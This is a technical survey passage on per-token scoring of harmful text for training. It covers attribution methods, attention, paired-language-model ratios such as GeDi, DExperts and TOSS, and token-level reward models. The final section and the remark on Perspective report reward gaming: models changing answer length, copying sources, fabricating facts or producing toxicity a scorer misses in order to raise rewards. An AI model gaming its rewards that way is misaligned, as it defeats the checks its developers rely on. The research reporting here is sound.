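The methods also disagree because of their own biases. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should have picked every position and every token equally often. Plain gradients on ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but preferred full stops to commas. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which is a reason to distrust outliers. In a training corpus, a position bias would lower the weights of some words because of where they appear.

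Token scores also depend on the choice of classifier. Thackshanaramana (2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less for pairs such as a tree-based and a linear model. Two toxicity classifiers with equal accuracy could therefore produce different token weights for the same corpus.

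*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree on them. That would make the token weights depend less on the choice of method, but the methods could still agree on a harmless word that the classifier has learned to rely on. Other work improves individual methods. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) gives the example of a negative film review, "It is very slow." An earlier leading method failed to pick out "slow", and the new method ranks it first.

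### The dispute over attention

Attention weights have drawn the most criticism. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights which explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTM classifiers. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and the correlation with erasure was about 0.30. Models that averaged the word vectors without mixing in their neighbours had much higher correlations between attention and gradients, from 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks.

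The best-known example comes from the second test in "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019). A classifier rated a review as negative with most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. They concluded that neither word could be called the reason for the prediction.

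In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each review, detached from the network that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention only needs to provide one possible explanation, so the existence of another doesn't refute it.

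They then gave the attention weights from a trained LSTM to a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the simple model had an F1 of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model deliberately trained to attend to different words. This test is more relevant to training scores because it shows that the weights carry information about individual words, even if they don't fully explain the LSTM's decision.

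Later work hasn't settled the question. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) concluded from experiments with people that attention fails as an explanation, even though they chose tasks where it correlates with other measures. They judged attention by whether it improves people's trust in a model and reliance on it, which has little bearing on per-token training weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as partial transparency and checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights to see how the predictions change. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention weights into established attribution methods.

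Recent critics ask for experiments that change a model's attention and measure the effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute mostly concerned classifiers, and applies this kind of test to models that generate text. The dispute matters for generated text too, because some reward models use attention to divide a reward among tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that switched off individual heads. The heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important for the task, and some heads with lower weights proved essential for unusual inputs. An average over all the heads of a layer, like the one Pavlopoulos and colleagues took from BERT, counts every head equally regardless of its importance.

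## Scoring tokens by comparing two language models

Attribution methods split a classifier's score among tokens after the score has been computed, and different methods produce different splits. A classifier made of two language models, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text, avoids this problem because its score is already a sum with one term per token.

### From Bayes' rule to a token score

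For a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the text is toxic:

P(toxic | x) / P(non-toxic | x) = [P(toxic) / P(non-toxic)] × [P(x | toxic) / P(x | non-toxic)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on how common toxic texts are. The second comes from class-conditional language models, which give next-token probabilities for a named kind of text. Such a model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The second factor is therefore a product of ratios, one per token, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

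log-odds(toxic | x) = log prior odds + Σₜ sₜ

sₜ = log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, toxic) − log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, non-toxic)

The score sₜ equals the token's loss under the non-toxic model minus its loss under the toxic one, so any program that trains language models can compute it.

For example, the two models might give the five words of "Pruning is a stupid chore" the ratios 1, 1.2, 0.9, 20 and 0.5.

| Token | Ratio | Score | Probability that the text is toxic, up to this token |
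|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| is | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.545 |
| a | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.519 |
| stupid | 20 | 3.00 | 0.956 |
| chore | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.915 |

The product of the ratios is 10.8. With even prior odds, the probability that the sentence is toxic is 10.8/11.8, or 0.915. The scores add up to 2.38, the logarithm of 10.8. "Stupid" alone scores more than the total. "Chore" has a negative score because a toxic writer would more often have gone on to insult a person. If only 1% of texts were toxic, the probability would fall to about 0.10, but the token scores would stay the same.

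The last column is a poor source of training weights because it gives "chore" 0.915, although that word is evidence against toxicity, and every later word would also start from a high value. The score doesn't carry over from one token to the next, because it measures how much each token changes the log-odds. A trainer who wants soft weights could use the inverse of the ratio, capped at 1, which would give "stupid" a weight of 0.05, "is" 0.83, and the other three words 1.

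The token scores add up exactly to the two models' score for the whole text, even when that score is wrong. Each token's score also depends on the words before it. After "You are a stupid", even a model of polite text predicts an insult, so "idiot" may score lower than it would after "You are an".

### GeDi and DExperts

Most systems that compute this ratio were built to steer a language model as it writes, making it less likely to choose tokens typical of toxic text.

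Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a single model for both classes in *GeDi*. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on texts that each began with a control code, a word naming the text's class. To compare the classes, they ran the model on the same text twice, once with each code. For toxicity, they trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic online comments and used it to steer a GPT-2 about four times as large. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters gave the larger model's text an average toxicity of 1.45 without steering, and 1.17 and 1.13 with two versions of GeDi.

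The comparison also removes what the two classes have in common. Fine-tuning a model on film reviews raises the probability of words like "cinematic" throughout, whether the control code specifies a positive or a negative review, and this shared effect cancels out in the ratio.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two separate models, an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. Their steered model chooses the next token with a probability proportional to

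P(xₜ) × [P⁺(xₜ) / P⁻(xₜ)]^α

where P is the model being steered, P⁺ the expert, P⁻ the anti-expert, and α the strength of the steering. The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is −sₜ. About 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic went to the anti-expert, and 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic went to the expert.

A ratio can catch harmful uses of ordinary words, which a list of rude words can't. In their opening example, the anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". "Her" is an ordinary pronoun, but here it turns the sentence towards violence.

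Two of their findings are useful for scoring a corpus with little compute or data. Experts based on the smallest GPT-2 steered the large one as well as bigger experts did. Training on about 650 toxic comments and as much non-toxic text took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and the resulting experts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. More data worked better.

The choice of non-toxic model also matters. When Liu and colleagues dropped the expert and compared the anti-expert with the original GPT-2, the steered model produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 19.1% of prompts, compared with 12.8% for the full method, and its text was less fluent. They attributed this to a weaker contrast, since the original GPT-2 had learned from web pages and the anti-expert from comments. A token score from such a pair would partly measure how typical the token is of comments.

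### FUDGE and Director

A classifier that reads from left to right can supply the same score without a pair of language models. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on every prefix of every text, labelling each prefix with the label of the full text. A formal letter of 100 tokens gives 100 training examples, each labelled formal. The classifier learns to estimate from the beginning of a text the probability that the full text will be formal.

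By Bayes' rule, sₜ is the change in log-odds from before token t to after it. In the table above, the probability rises from 0.519 to 0.956 at "stupid", an increase of 3.00 in log-odds, which is the token's score. In some reward models, a token's reward is similarly a change in the expected outcome.

Such a score reflects what is likely to come next, as FUDGE shows. When steered towards the topic of space, the system wrote about a "mysterious ship" because the phrase leads easily to a mention of Earth, even though "ship" wasn't on its list of space words. A toxicity classifier or a ratio of two language models could likewise give the harmless word "You're" a positive score before any insult appears.

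Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and formality. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) dealt with toxicity by adding a second output layer to the language model itself. The usual layer predicts the next token. The new one estimates the probability that the text would have the desired label if a given token came next, for every token in the vocabulary. Both layers share the rest of the network, and the training loss is L_LM + γ L_class, the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a weighted classification loss.

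For toxicity, the researchers copied each text's label to all its tokens, so "pruning" counts as toxic in a toxic comment and as safe in a harmless one. The layer can only learn how often texts that begin the same way are toxic. FUDGE estimates the same thing, so a trainer would again use the change in the estimate from one token to the next. When tokens are labelled individually, the layer's output is itself a token score. Arora and colleagues did this for repetition, using a program that labelled every token inside a repeated phrase. On their measure of repetition (lower is better), plain GPT-2 scored 74.8, unlikelihood training on single tokens 32.1, and Director 22.9. Unlikelihood training on whole generated sequences did better than Director, at 16.3.

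GeDi's main advantage is speed during generation, because two runs of the model score every possible next token, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a separate run for each candidate. This advantage disappears when the text already exists, since a trainer scoring a corpus only needs the score of the token that is actually there. A left-to-right classifier like FUDGE's can score the tokens at every position in a single run, while GeDi and DExperts need two.

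### How accurate the scores are

The published results mostly measure how well the methods steer replies, not how accurately they score tokens. An independent classifier judged 90.3% of Director's replies to toxic messages safe, compared with 62.8% for FUDGE and 60.7% for the unsteered model. Human raters judged 107 of 150 Director replies safe, compared with 54 of the unsteered model's. A method can steer well with rough token scores if it changes the model's token probabilities strongly enough. Arora and colleagues print some examples with the value Director's classifier gives each token, and toxic tokens get low values in them.

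Krause and colleagues measured classification accuracy, though only for whole texts and not for toxicity. Earlier research had found that ordinary classifiers do better than language models when training data are plentiful, so they expected the same and added a second term to the loss that rewards the model for identifying the right class. This raised accuracy on film reviews and on two tests of logical inference, and on the inference tests the models nearly matched BERT.

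But it also made them worse at predicting text. The scores consist entirely of token probabilities, so a change that improves document classification could make individual token scores less reliable. The GeDi, DExperts, FUDGE and Director experiments didn't test for this, because none of them compared token scores with spans that people had marked. Their scores therefore can't be compared with the taggers' F1.

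### Using the ratio in training

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can undo its safety training, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio as a training score to reduce this problem. Its method, TOSS, fine-tunes one copy of the model on harmful conversations and another on useful ones. A token's score is its loss under the useful copy minus its loss under the harmful copy. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset by this score, masks the loss on the top 10% and fine-tunes the original model on the rest.

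The test used 90,000 ordinary instructions with answers, mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared the answers of each new model, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, with those of a model trained on the full mixture. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the new model. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples. TOSS-Pro retrains the harmful copy on the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, then scores all the tokens again.

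| Method | Safety, Anthropic test | Safety, HEx-PHI test | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Masking random tokens | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 |
| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 |

Masking random tokens won 65% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, so a gain of 15 points there means little, but TOSS's lead is far larger. Its lead was smaller on an older Llama 2 model, with 69.9 on HEx-PHI and 57.3 for usefulness.

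Averaging the scores over each example and dropping whole examples gave much worse results. So did masking the top 10% of tokens within each example, on the safety tests, because harmful examples contain far more than their share of harmful tokens. This supports using the raw ratio, which can be compared between texts, unlike attributions rescaled to add up to 1.

Using only one of the two copies also failed. Scores from the harmful copy alone improved safety but greatly reduced usefulness, and scores from the useful copy alone improved usefulness but not safety.

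TOSS sometimes masks text that isn't harmful. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model most at the first few tokens of an answer, where it replaced refusals with openings that agree to help. These openings are harmless in themselves, but learning them makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Masking the first five tokens of every answer improved safety a little but made the model less useful.

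The test conditions probably favoured the method. The harmful copy was trained on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and the harmful fine-tuning examples came from the same source. The useful copy's training data and the ordinary examples also came from closely related collections. The scores may therefore reflect the style of each collection as well as harm, and they might work less well on data of unknown origin.

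*TIS-DPO* (2024) uses a similar ratio to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It estimates each token's reward as the log-ratio of its probabilities under two models, one that favours high-reward tokens and one that favours low-reward tokens. It then limits the estimate to a fixed range before turning it into a weight, because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate training.

Li and colleagues note that earlier token selection methods for pretraining looked for informative tokens and didn't try to remove harmful ones. Rathi and Radford did remove unwanted content from pretraining data token by token, but they scored the tokens with a classifier that reads in both directions.

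### Words that come later

Their reason was that a left-to-right score can't use the words that follow. It may become clear only later in a sentence whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. In "Pruning is a stupid chore", the score of "stupid" is fixed before "chore" appears. The later word makes the sentence as a whole seem less harmful, but "stupid" keeps its score of 3.00 and the trainer still masks it.

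The opposite error leaves harmful text in training. If a sentence only becomes hostile at its last word, that word gets the entire score, and the words leading up to it keep their full training weight.

Krause and colleagues saw a side effect of this while steering. Their toxicity model can't assign a high probability that a text is harmless until the text ends, so the steered model sometimes stopped mid-sentence, apparently because stopping ruled out any later toxic text. They fixed this by raising the prior odds that a text is non-toxic to about seven to one.

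Two-way context is possible with a pair of models. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, fine-tuned two copies of BART, a model that fills in missing words, on toxic and non-toxic comments. Their program hides one token at a time, and each copy predicts the missing token from the words on both sides. The token's score is the distance between the two sets of predictions:

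d = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the remark "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a racist allusion to slavery, the program identified "cotton" and replaced it. Two earlier rewriting systems left the word in, although all three had been trained on the same openly toxic comments.

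This distance has drawbacks as a training score. It depends on the predictions for a position and ignores which word is there, so a polite word can score high where the toxic model expected an insult. MaRCo can correct this in its second step, when another model can put the original word back, but a trainer who masks the token has no such step. The program also divides each distance by the average for the text, so even a harmless text has a high-scoring token, as with rescaled attributions. The sum property doesn't hold either, because the probabilities of each word given all the others don't multiply to the probability of the text.

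Each token's score could be averaged with the score from a second pair of language models that read from right to left. If the models were exact, the averages would still add up to the log-odds, because the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole text in either direction. "Stupid" would then get some credit from "chore".

### Typical of toxic text, or toxic

The ratio measures how typical a token is of one collection of texts compared with another, and the two collections may differ in more than toxicity. Suppose a group's name is one word in 1,000 in toxic comments and one in 5,000 in the others. Models that ignore context would give the name a ratio of 5 and a score of 1.6, although it is harmless. Context helps, since both models may expect the name equally in a sentence about a census, but it doesn't correct for a topic or writing style that runs through a whole comment.

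Dialect is the most worrying case. Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text by racial minorities and of text that mentions minority identities. If the annotators of the training comments had the same bias, the toxic model would learn a dialect's ordinary spellings and grammar as signs of toxicity. Each word might score only slightly above zero, but with soft weights the language model would learn less from everything written in that dialect. Hallinan and colleagues also warn that automatic detoxification could diminish what marginalised groups say.

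In another of their examples, the program treated a group's name as the harmful part. Given "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around", it deleted only "black". That makes sense for a rewrite, because what remains is only a complaint about crowds. Used as training scores, the same output would mask the group's name and train the language model on "I hate living here" at full weight.

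### Rare words and long texts

Rare words can get extreme scores by accident. If the toxic model gives a misspelled name a probability of 0.00002 and the non-toxic model gives it 0.000001, the ratio is 20, the same as for "stupid" in the example, but neither model has seen enough such words to estimate their probabilities well. This problem is less visible in steering because DExperts considers only tokens to which the steered model assigns a fairly high probability, and FUDGE considers only the top 200 candidates. A web corpus is full of unlikely tokens, and a trainer has to score them all. The limits that *TIS-DPO* sets on its log-ratios reduce the damage, but a limit high enough to preserve an insult's score also preserves the score of a misspelling with the same ratio.

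Small errors also add up. Suppose the non-toxic model is slightly worse than the toxic one at predicting a certain kind of text, so every harmless token scores 0.05 too high. Over 200 tokens the error totals 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one that a harmless text is toxic.

GeDi deals with this by dividing each text's log-probability by its length and multiplying by a learned constant. If the constant were 5, the five-word sentence about pruning would keep its toxic probability of 0.915. In a 200-token post whose other tokens all scored zero, the same sentence would give the post a toxic probability of only 0.515. The correction therefore makes an insult count for less in a longer text.

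Thresholding the raw token scores avoids most of this. An error of 0.05 hardly matters beside a score of 3, and the length of the text doesn't affect the calculation.

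## Reward models that score every token

The log-ratio score compares a language model trained on toxic text with one trained on ordinary text, whereas a reward model learns from choices between answers. People, or a language model in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce answers with high rewards. A token-level reward model scores every token of an answer, so its output could also serve as a per-token training score.

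### One number per response

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the preferred answer gets 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives a probability of 0.73 to the choice that people made, and the loss is 0.31. The loss uses only the model's output at the last token of each answer.

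Many ways of dividing an answer's reward among its tokens fit the preferences equally well. Suppose an answer with a reward of 0.5 contains good advice on pruning and the word "silly". A reward of −1 for "silly" and a total of 1.5 for the advice would give the same loss as an even split, because both add up to 0.5. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven ordinary reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given complete answers, they picked the preferred one in 84% to 94% of pairs. Given only the first half of each answer, they did so in 48% to 60% of pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

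### Marks from people

Wu and colleagues had 15 trained workers read a model's answers to factual questions and mark the passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or false. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of these passages. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a part-sentence was irrelevant or repetitive, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore trained their reward models on part-sentences and whole sentences instead of the exact passages marked.

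The reward models read the answer with a separator before each unit and predict at each separator whether the unit that follows contains an error. Training uses an ordinary classification loss. During reinforcement learning, the last token of a unit gets +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 otherwise, multiplied by a weight for the type of error. A third model gives the whole answer one reward for completeness.

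In 30.5% of comparisons, annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of a model trained with one overall reward. They preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking whole answers.

The toxicity experiment used no human annotations, because its sentence rewards came from changes in Perspective's score. Training with these rewards lowered toxicity and kept the text fluent. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 9.8, compared with 11.8 after training with one reward per answer and 9.6 for the original GPT-2. On the same prompts, toxicity was 0.081, compared with 0.154 for GeDi and 0.136 for DExperts, which both had perplexities above 22. But Perspective both supplied the rewards and measured the toxicity, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to produce toxic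 text that Perspective misses.

### Edits by a language model

Human annotation is expensive, so two groups had a language model correct rejected answers with as few changes as possible and treated the changed tokens as the faulty ones.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, had Claude 2 make the edits. Their reward model gives each token a reward rₜ, and an answer's reward is the average over its T tokens. They put this average into the standard preference loss, with the edited answer i as the preferred one and the original j as the rejected one. If unchanged tokens have the same rewards in both answers and the answers are equally long, those tokens cancel out:

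L ≈ −log σ( (1/Tᵢ) Σ rₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − (1/Tⱼ) Σ rₜ⁽ʲ⁾ )

Both sums include only the changed tokens, so training raises the rewards of Claude's replacements and lowers those of the tokens they replaced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that this way of allocating rewards works.

They tested it with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and Claude judged general helpfulness. The trained model's answers beat those of a reference model in 51.6% of comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 46.5%, a figure the researchers took from an earlier paper. Most of the gain came from the edited data. A model trained on the same edits with one reward per answer scored 51.2%, a difference within the 1.8-point margin of error.

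*TLCR* (2024) had GPT-4 edit the rejected answer after also seeing the preferred one. A program then finds the smallest set of changes between the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced get the label 0, tokens it put in get 1, and unchanged tokens get 0.5. A discriminator, which is a classifier that reads the answer from left to right, learns to output a probability D for each token with the loss

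L = −p log D − (1 − p) log(1 − D)

where p is the label. The token's reward is rₜ = 2D − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.

This loss is smallest when D equals the average label of a token in its context. If GPT-4 removes "stupid" from a certain kind of sentence 70% of the time and keeps it otherwise, the average label is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the reward is −0.7. In general, a perfectly trained discriminator would give each token a reward equal to the probability that the editor added it minus the probability that the editor removed it. The actual discriminator matched GPT-4's labels on 81.4% of held-out tokens. Accuracy on the edited tokens could still be poor if most tokens are unchanged.

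On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 general questions from 1 to 10, the model trained with these rewards scored 5.04. Training with one reward per answer scored 4.68, and rounding the token rewards to −1, 0 or 1 scored 4.89. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' result, the edited data didn't help without token rewards. A model trained on pairs of original and edited answers, with one reward per answer, scored only 4.21.

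### Dividing the response's reward

A third approach keeps an ordinary reward model and divides its number among the tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights. They average the heads of the last layer, rescale the weights of the answer's tokens to add up to 1, and give each token its share αₜ of the answer's reward:

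rₜ = αₜ × r(x, y)

The method needs no new labels, no new loss and almost no extra computation.

Chan and colleagues prove that a language model that is optimal for these token rewards is also optimal for the original reward, because the token rewards always add up to the answer's reward and so leave the ranking of answers unchanged. The same holds for any other split that preserves the total, even an absurd one, so the proof is not evidence that attention finds the right tokens.

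The researchers compared the attention split with a single reward at the end and with an even split. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Attention split | Even split | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Helpful dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

In dialogue, the even split achieved most of the gain, so having some reward at every token mattered more than how much each token got. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model's answers to the single-reward model's in 69% of comparisons.

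Under the attention split, every token gets a reward with the same sign. If an answer with good gardening advice and one insult gets a reward of 1.5, and 40% of the attention falls on the insulting word "silly", that word gets +0.6, probably the highest reward in the answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest an attribution method that allows negative scores. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried SHAP and LIME in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, but they also turn the scores into positive shares. *SCAR* (2025) computes Shapley values for segments of the answer, on the grounds that attention is only a heuristic proxy for importance.

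Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the reward in two steps, first among sentences and then among each sentence's tokens. Their program replaces each sentence with several variants, records how the reward changes, and fits a vector vᵢ that describes which changes in the sentence's meaning affect the reward. It then solves for positive numbers β that satisfy

uᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) βⱼ and uᵢβᵢ = 1

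and gives sentence i the fraction uᵢ/Σu of the answer's reward. If two sentences have unrelated vectors and one vector is twice as long, that sentence gets two thirds. The condition comes from bargaining theory and keeps any one sentence from taking everything. Within a sentence, a small network assigns each token a positive number, and the token's share is that number divided by the sentence's total. The network learns its shares during reinforcement learning, and nobody labels any tokens.

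With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method won 51.5% of comparisons with Chan and colleagues' method and lost 38.0%. With a reward model as the judge, it won 48.7% and lost 43.8%. The two steps have the same weakness as attention, because all the shares are positive.

### Scoring the unfinished response

Nikulkov trains the reward model so that its output is meaningful at every token. If rₖ is the output after token k and r_K the output at the end, then rₖ should be the final reward to expect given the answer so far. The training data are ordinary preference pairs, and the loss adds two terms to the standard one:

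L = L_pref + 0.1 Σₖ (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)² + 0.01 Σₖ (rₖ − r_K)²

The last term pulls each output towards the final one. The same beginning can lead to many endings, so the squared error is smallest when the output is the expected reward, which is the average over those endings. The middle term pulls each output towards the next one, which reduces noise. In both terms, training adjusts only the earlier output and treats the later one as a fixed target.

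A token's score is the change it causes in the reward, dₖ = rₖ − rₖ₋₁, and these changes add up to the final reward. FUDGE's classifier gives a similar score, but it is trained on labelled texts instead of pairs.

With the new loss, the 32-billion-parameter model picked the preferred answer in 88.9% of pairs when it saw only the first half of each answer, up from 60.1%. Its accuracy on complete answers didn't change. The smallest model improved only from 48.0% to 63.5%. If a language model is asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 belongs, the reward model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right.

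On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first error in a maths solution, an eight-billion-parameter version trained on maths data had an average F1 of 44.9. Chan and colleagues' attention method scored 24.7, and a much larger model trained on a label for every step scored 78.3. So outcome labels carry some information about where an answer went wrong, but far less than step labels.

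In the reinforcement learning experiment, the language model still got one reward at the end, rather than the per-token changes as rewards. The prefix scores replaced the value model, which estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The resulting models were about as good as those trained with the usual method, and the most efficient set-up cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

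### Which results concern harm

Only Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment directly tests whether rewards given within a text make a model less harmful. *TLCR* and Chen and colleagues' paper both train on Anthropic's preference data, which cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but their main tests measure overall quality. Chen and colleagues also ran their model on four sets of harmful or toxic prompts and report that it kept its advantage in most settings. Xu and colleagues tested general helpfulness, and Chan and colleagues' dialogue work used only the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data.

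Nikulkov includes a safety test, but it grades whole answers. The new loss raised the safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 57.8 to 74.4 and that of the 14-billion version from 90.2 to 93.6, but the scores of the largest Qwen3 and a Llama model fell slightly. These scores cannot be compared with the F1 scores of toxic span taggers.

### One answer under two rules

A rule based on edits and a rule based on changes in prefix score can penalize different tokens. Suppose someone asks why their tomato plants died, and the answer is "You are a complete idiot". The smallest edit replaces "idiot" with "beginner", so *TLCR*'s rule penalizes only "idiot". For the prefix rule, suppose that after "You are a complete", the answer ends in "idiot" 80% of the time, with a final reward of −2, and in "beginner" 20% of the time, with a final reward of 1. The expected reward after "complete" is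 then 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.4. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Token | Reward if only edited tokens count | Expected final reward after the token | Change in prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| are | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| a | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| complete | 0 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| idiot | −1 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

The prefix rule gives "complete" the largest penalty because that word makes an insult likely. Most of the drop in score comes before "idiot", so "idiot" gets a smaller penalty. A trainer who masked only the lowest-scoring token would mask "complete" and train the language model to write "idiot" after it.

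The edit rule does better here, but its labels depend on how the editor revises the text. GPT-4 could reasonably have deleted the whole sentence, and then "You" and "are" would count as harmful too. An editor also corrects things unrelated to harm. *TLCR*'s discriminator gave a low reward to "samoosa", apparently for its spelling.

### Whether tokens are too small a unit

Several researchers doubt that a single token can have a meaningful reward. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* that a token often has no clear meaning by itself, and that even people find token preferences hard to label. Chen and colleagues add that preferences about whole answers are noisy, and that dividing them too finely amplifies the noise.

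Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, put the trade-off into a formula. If a text has K segments, and every token in segment k gets the segment's reward r̄ₖ instead of its own true reward rₜ, the total error is

err = Σₖ Σₜ (rₜ − r̄ₖ)² + K c²

where the inner sum runs over the tokens of segment k and c² is the noise in each reward. Take a ten-token passage in which an insult in the middle deserves −1 and the other nine tokens deserve 0. One average reward of −0.1 for the passage has an error of 0.9 + c². Ten token rewards have an error of 10c², so they are better only if c² is below 0.1. Three segments, with the insult as the middle one, have an error of 3c² and beat both unless the noise is very large.

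Splitting text at punctuation won't produce such segments. Li and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", where splitting at the comma produces a false statement. Their program starts a new segment wherever the token reward changes sharply. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of this method, because the boundaries come from the same noisy token rewards that the segments are supposed to improve. In tests of general ability, the segments raised win rates by about ten points over the same training methods without them.

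Qiu and colleagues score each sentence by subtracting the reward model's output at its start from the output at its end. A learned weighted sum of these differences gives the reward for the whole answer, which goes into the standard preference loss. The weights are necessary because, if they were all equal, the differences would add up to the final output minus the first, as in an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the sentence-level model was 2.7% more accurate than a response-level model. The language model trained with it won 58.5% of comparisons with one trained on response rewards and 53.4% with one trained on token rewards. It won 76.5% against a model whose sentence rewards were differences between the outputs of an ordinary reward model, which agrees with Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models judge unfinished answers badly. Wu and colleagues'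 toxicity rewards were also differences of this kind, but an insult is usually recognizable before the text is finished, while helpfulness often isn't.

Even in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the evidence against scoring individual tokens is mixed. Their full method won 54.5% of comparisons with a version that divided rewards only among sentences and lost 35.4%. Its lead over a version that refined only token rewards was smaller, and that version also ended training with a higher reward than the sentence-only one. But the token version was more likely to become unstable early in training at higher learning rates. Scoring tokens may therefore be worthwhile if something limits the noise.

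Harm may also need finer-grained rewards than helpfulness. Whether advice is useful depends on whole sentences, but toxic spans are mostly single words, and a sentence-level reward can't separate those words from the rest of the sentence.

### Gaming the rewards

When every token earns a reward, a language model can raise its total by changing the length of its answers without improving them. *TLCR* showed this by training with only positive or only negative rewards. The model wrote longer answers when all rewards were positive and shorter ones when all were negative, and its text became less fluent in both cases. The paper concludes that training needs both kinds of reward.

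Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left out one of their three reward models. Without the relevance rewards, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the language model copied passages from its sources. Without the factual rewards, it ignored the sources and made things up. Each reward had kept the model from exploiting another, so a model rewarded only for harmlessness will probably get worse in some other way.

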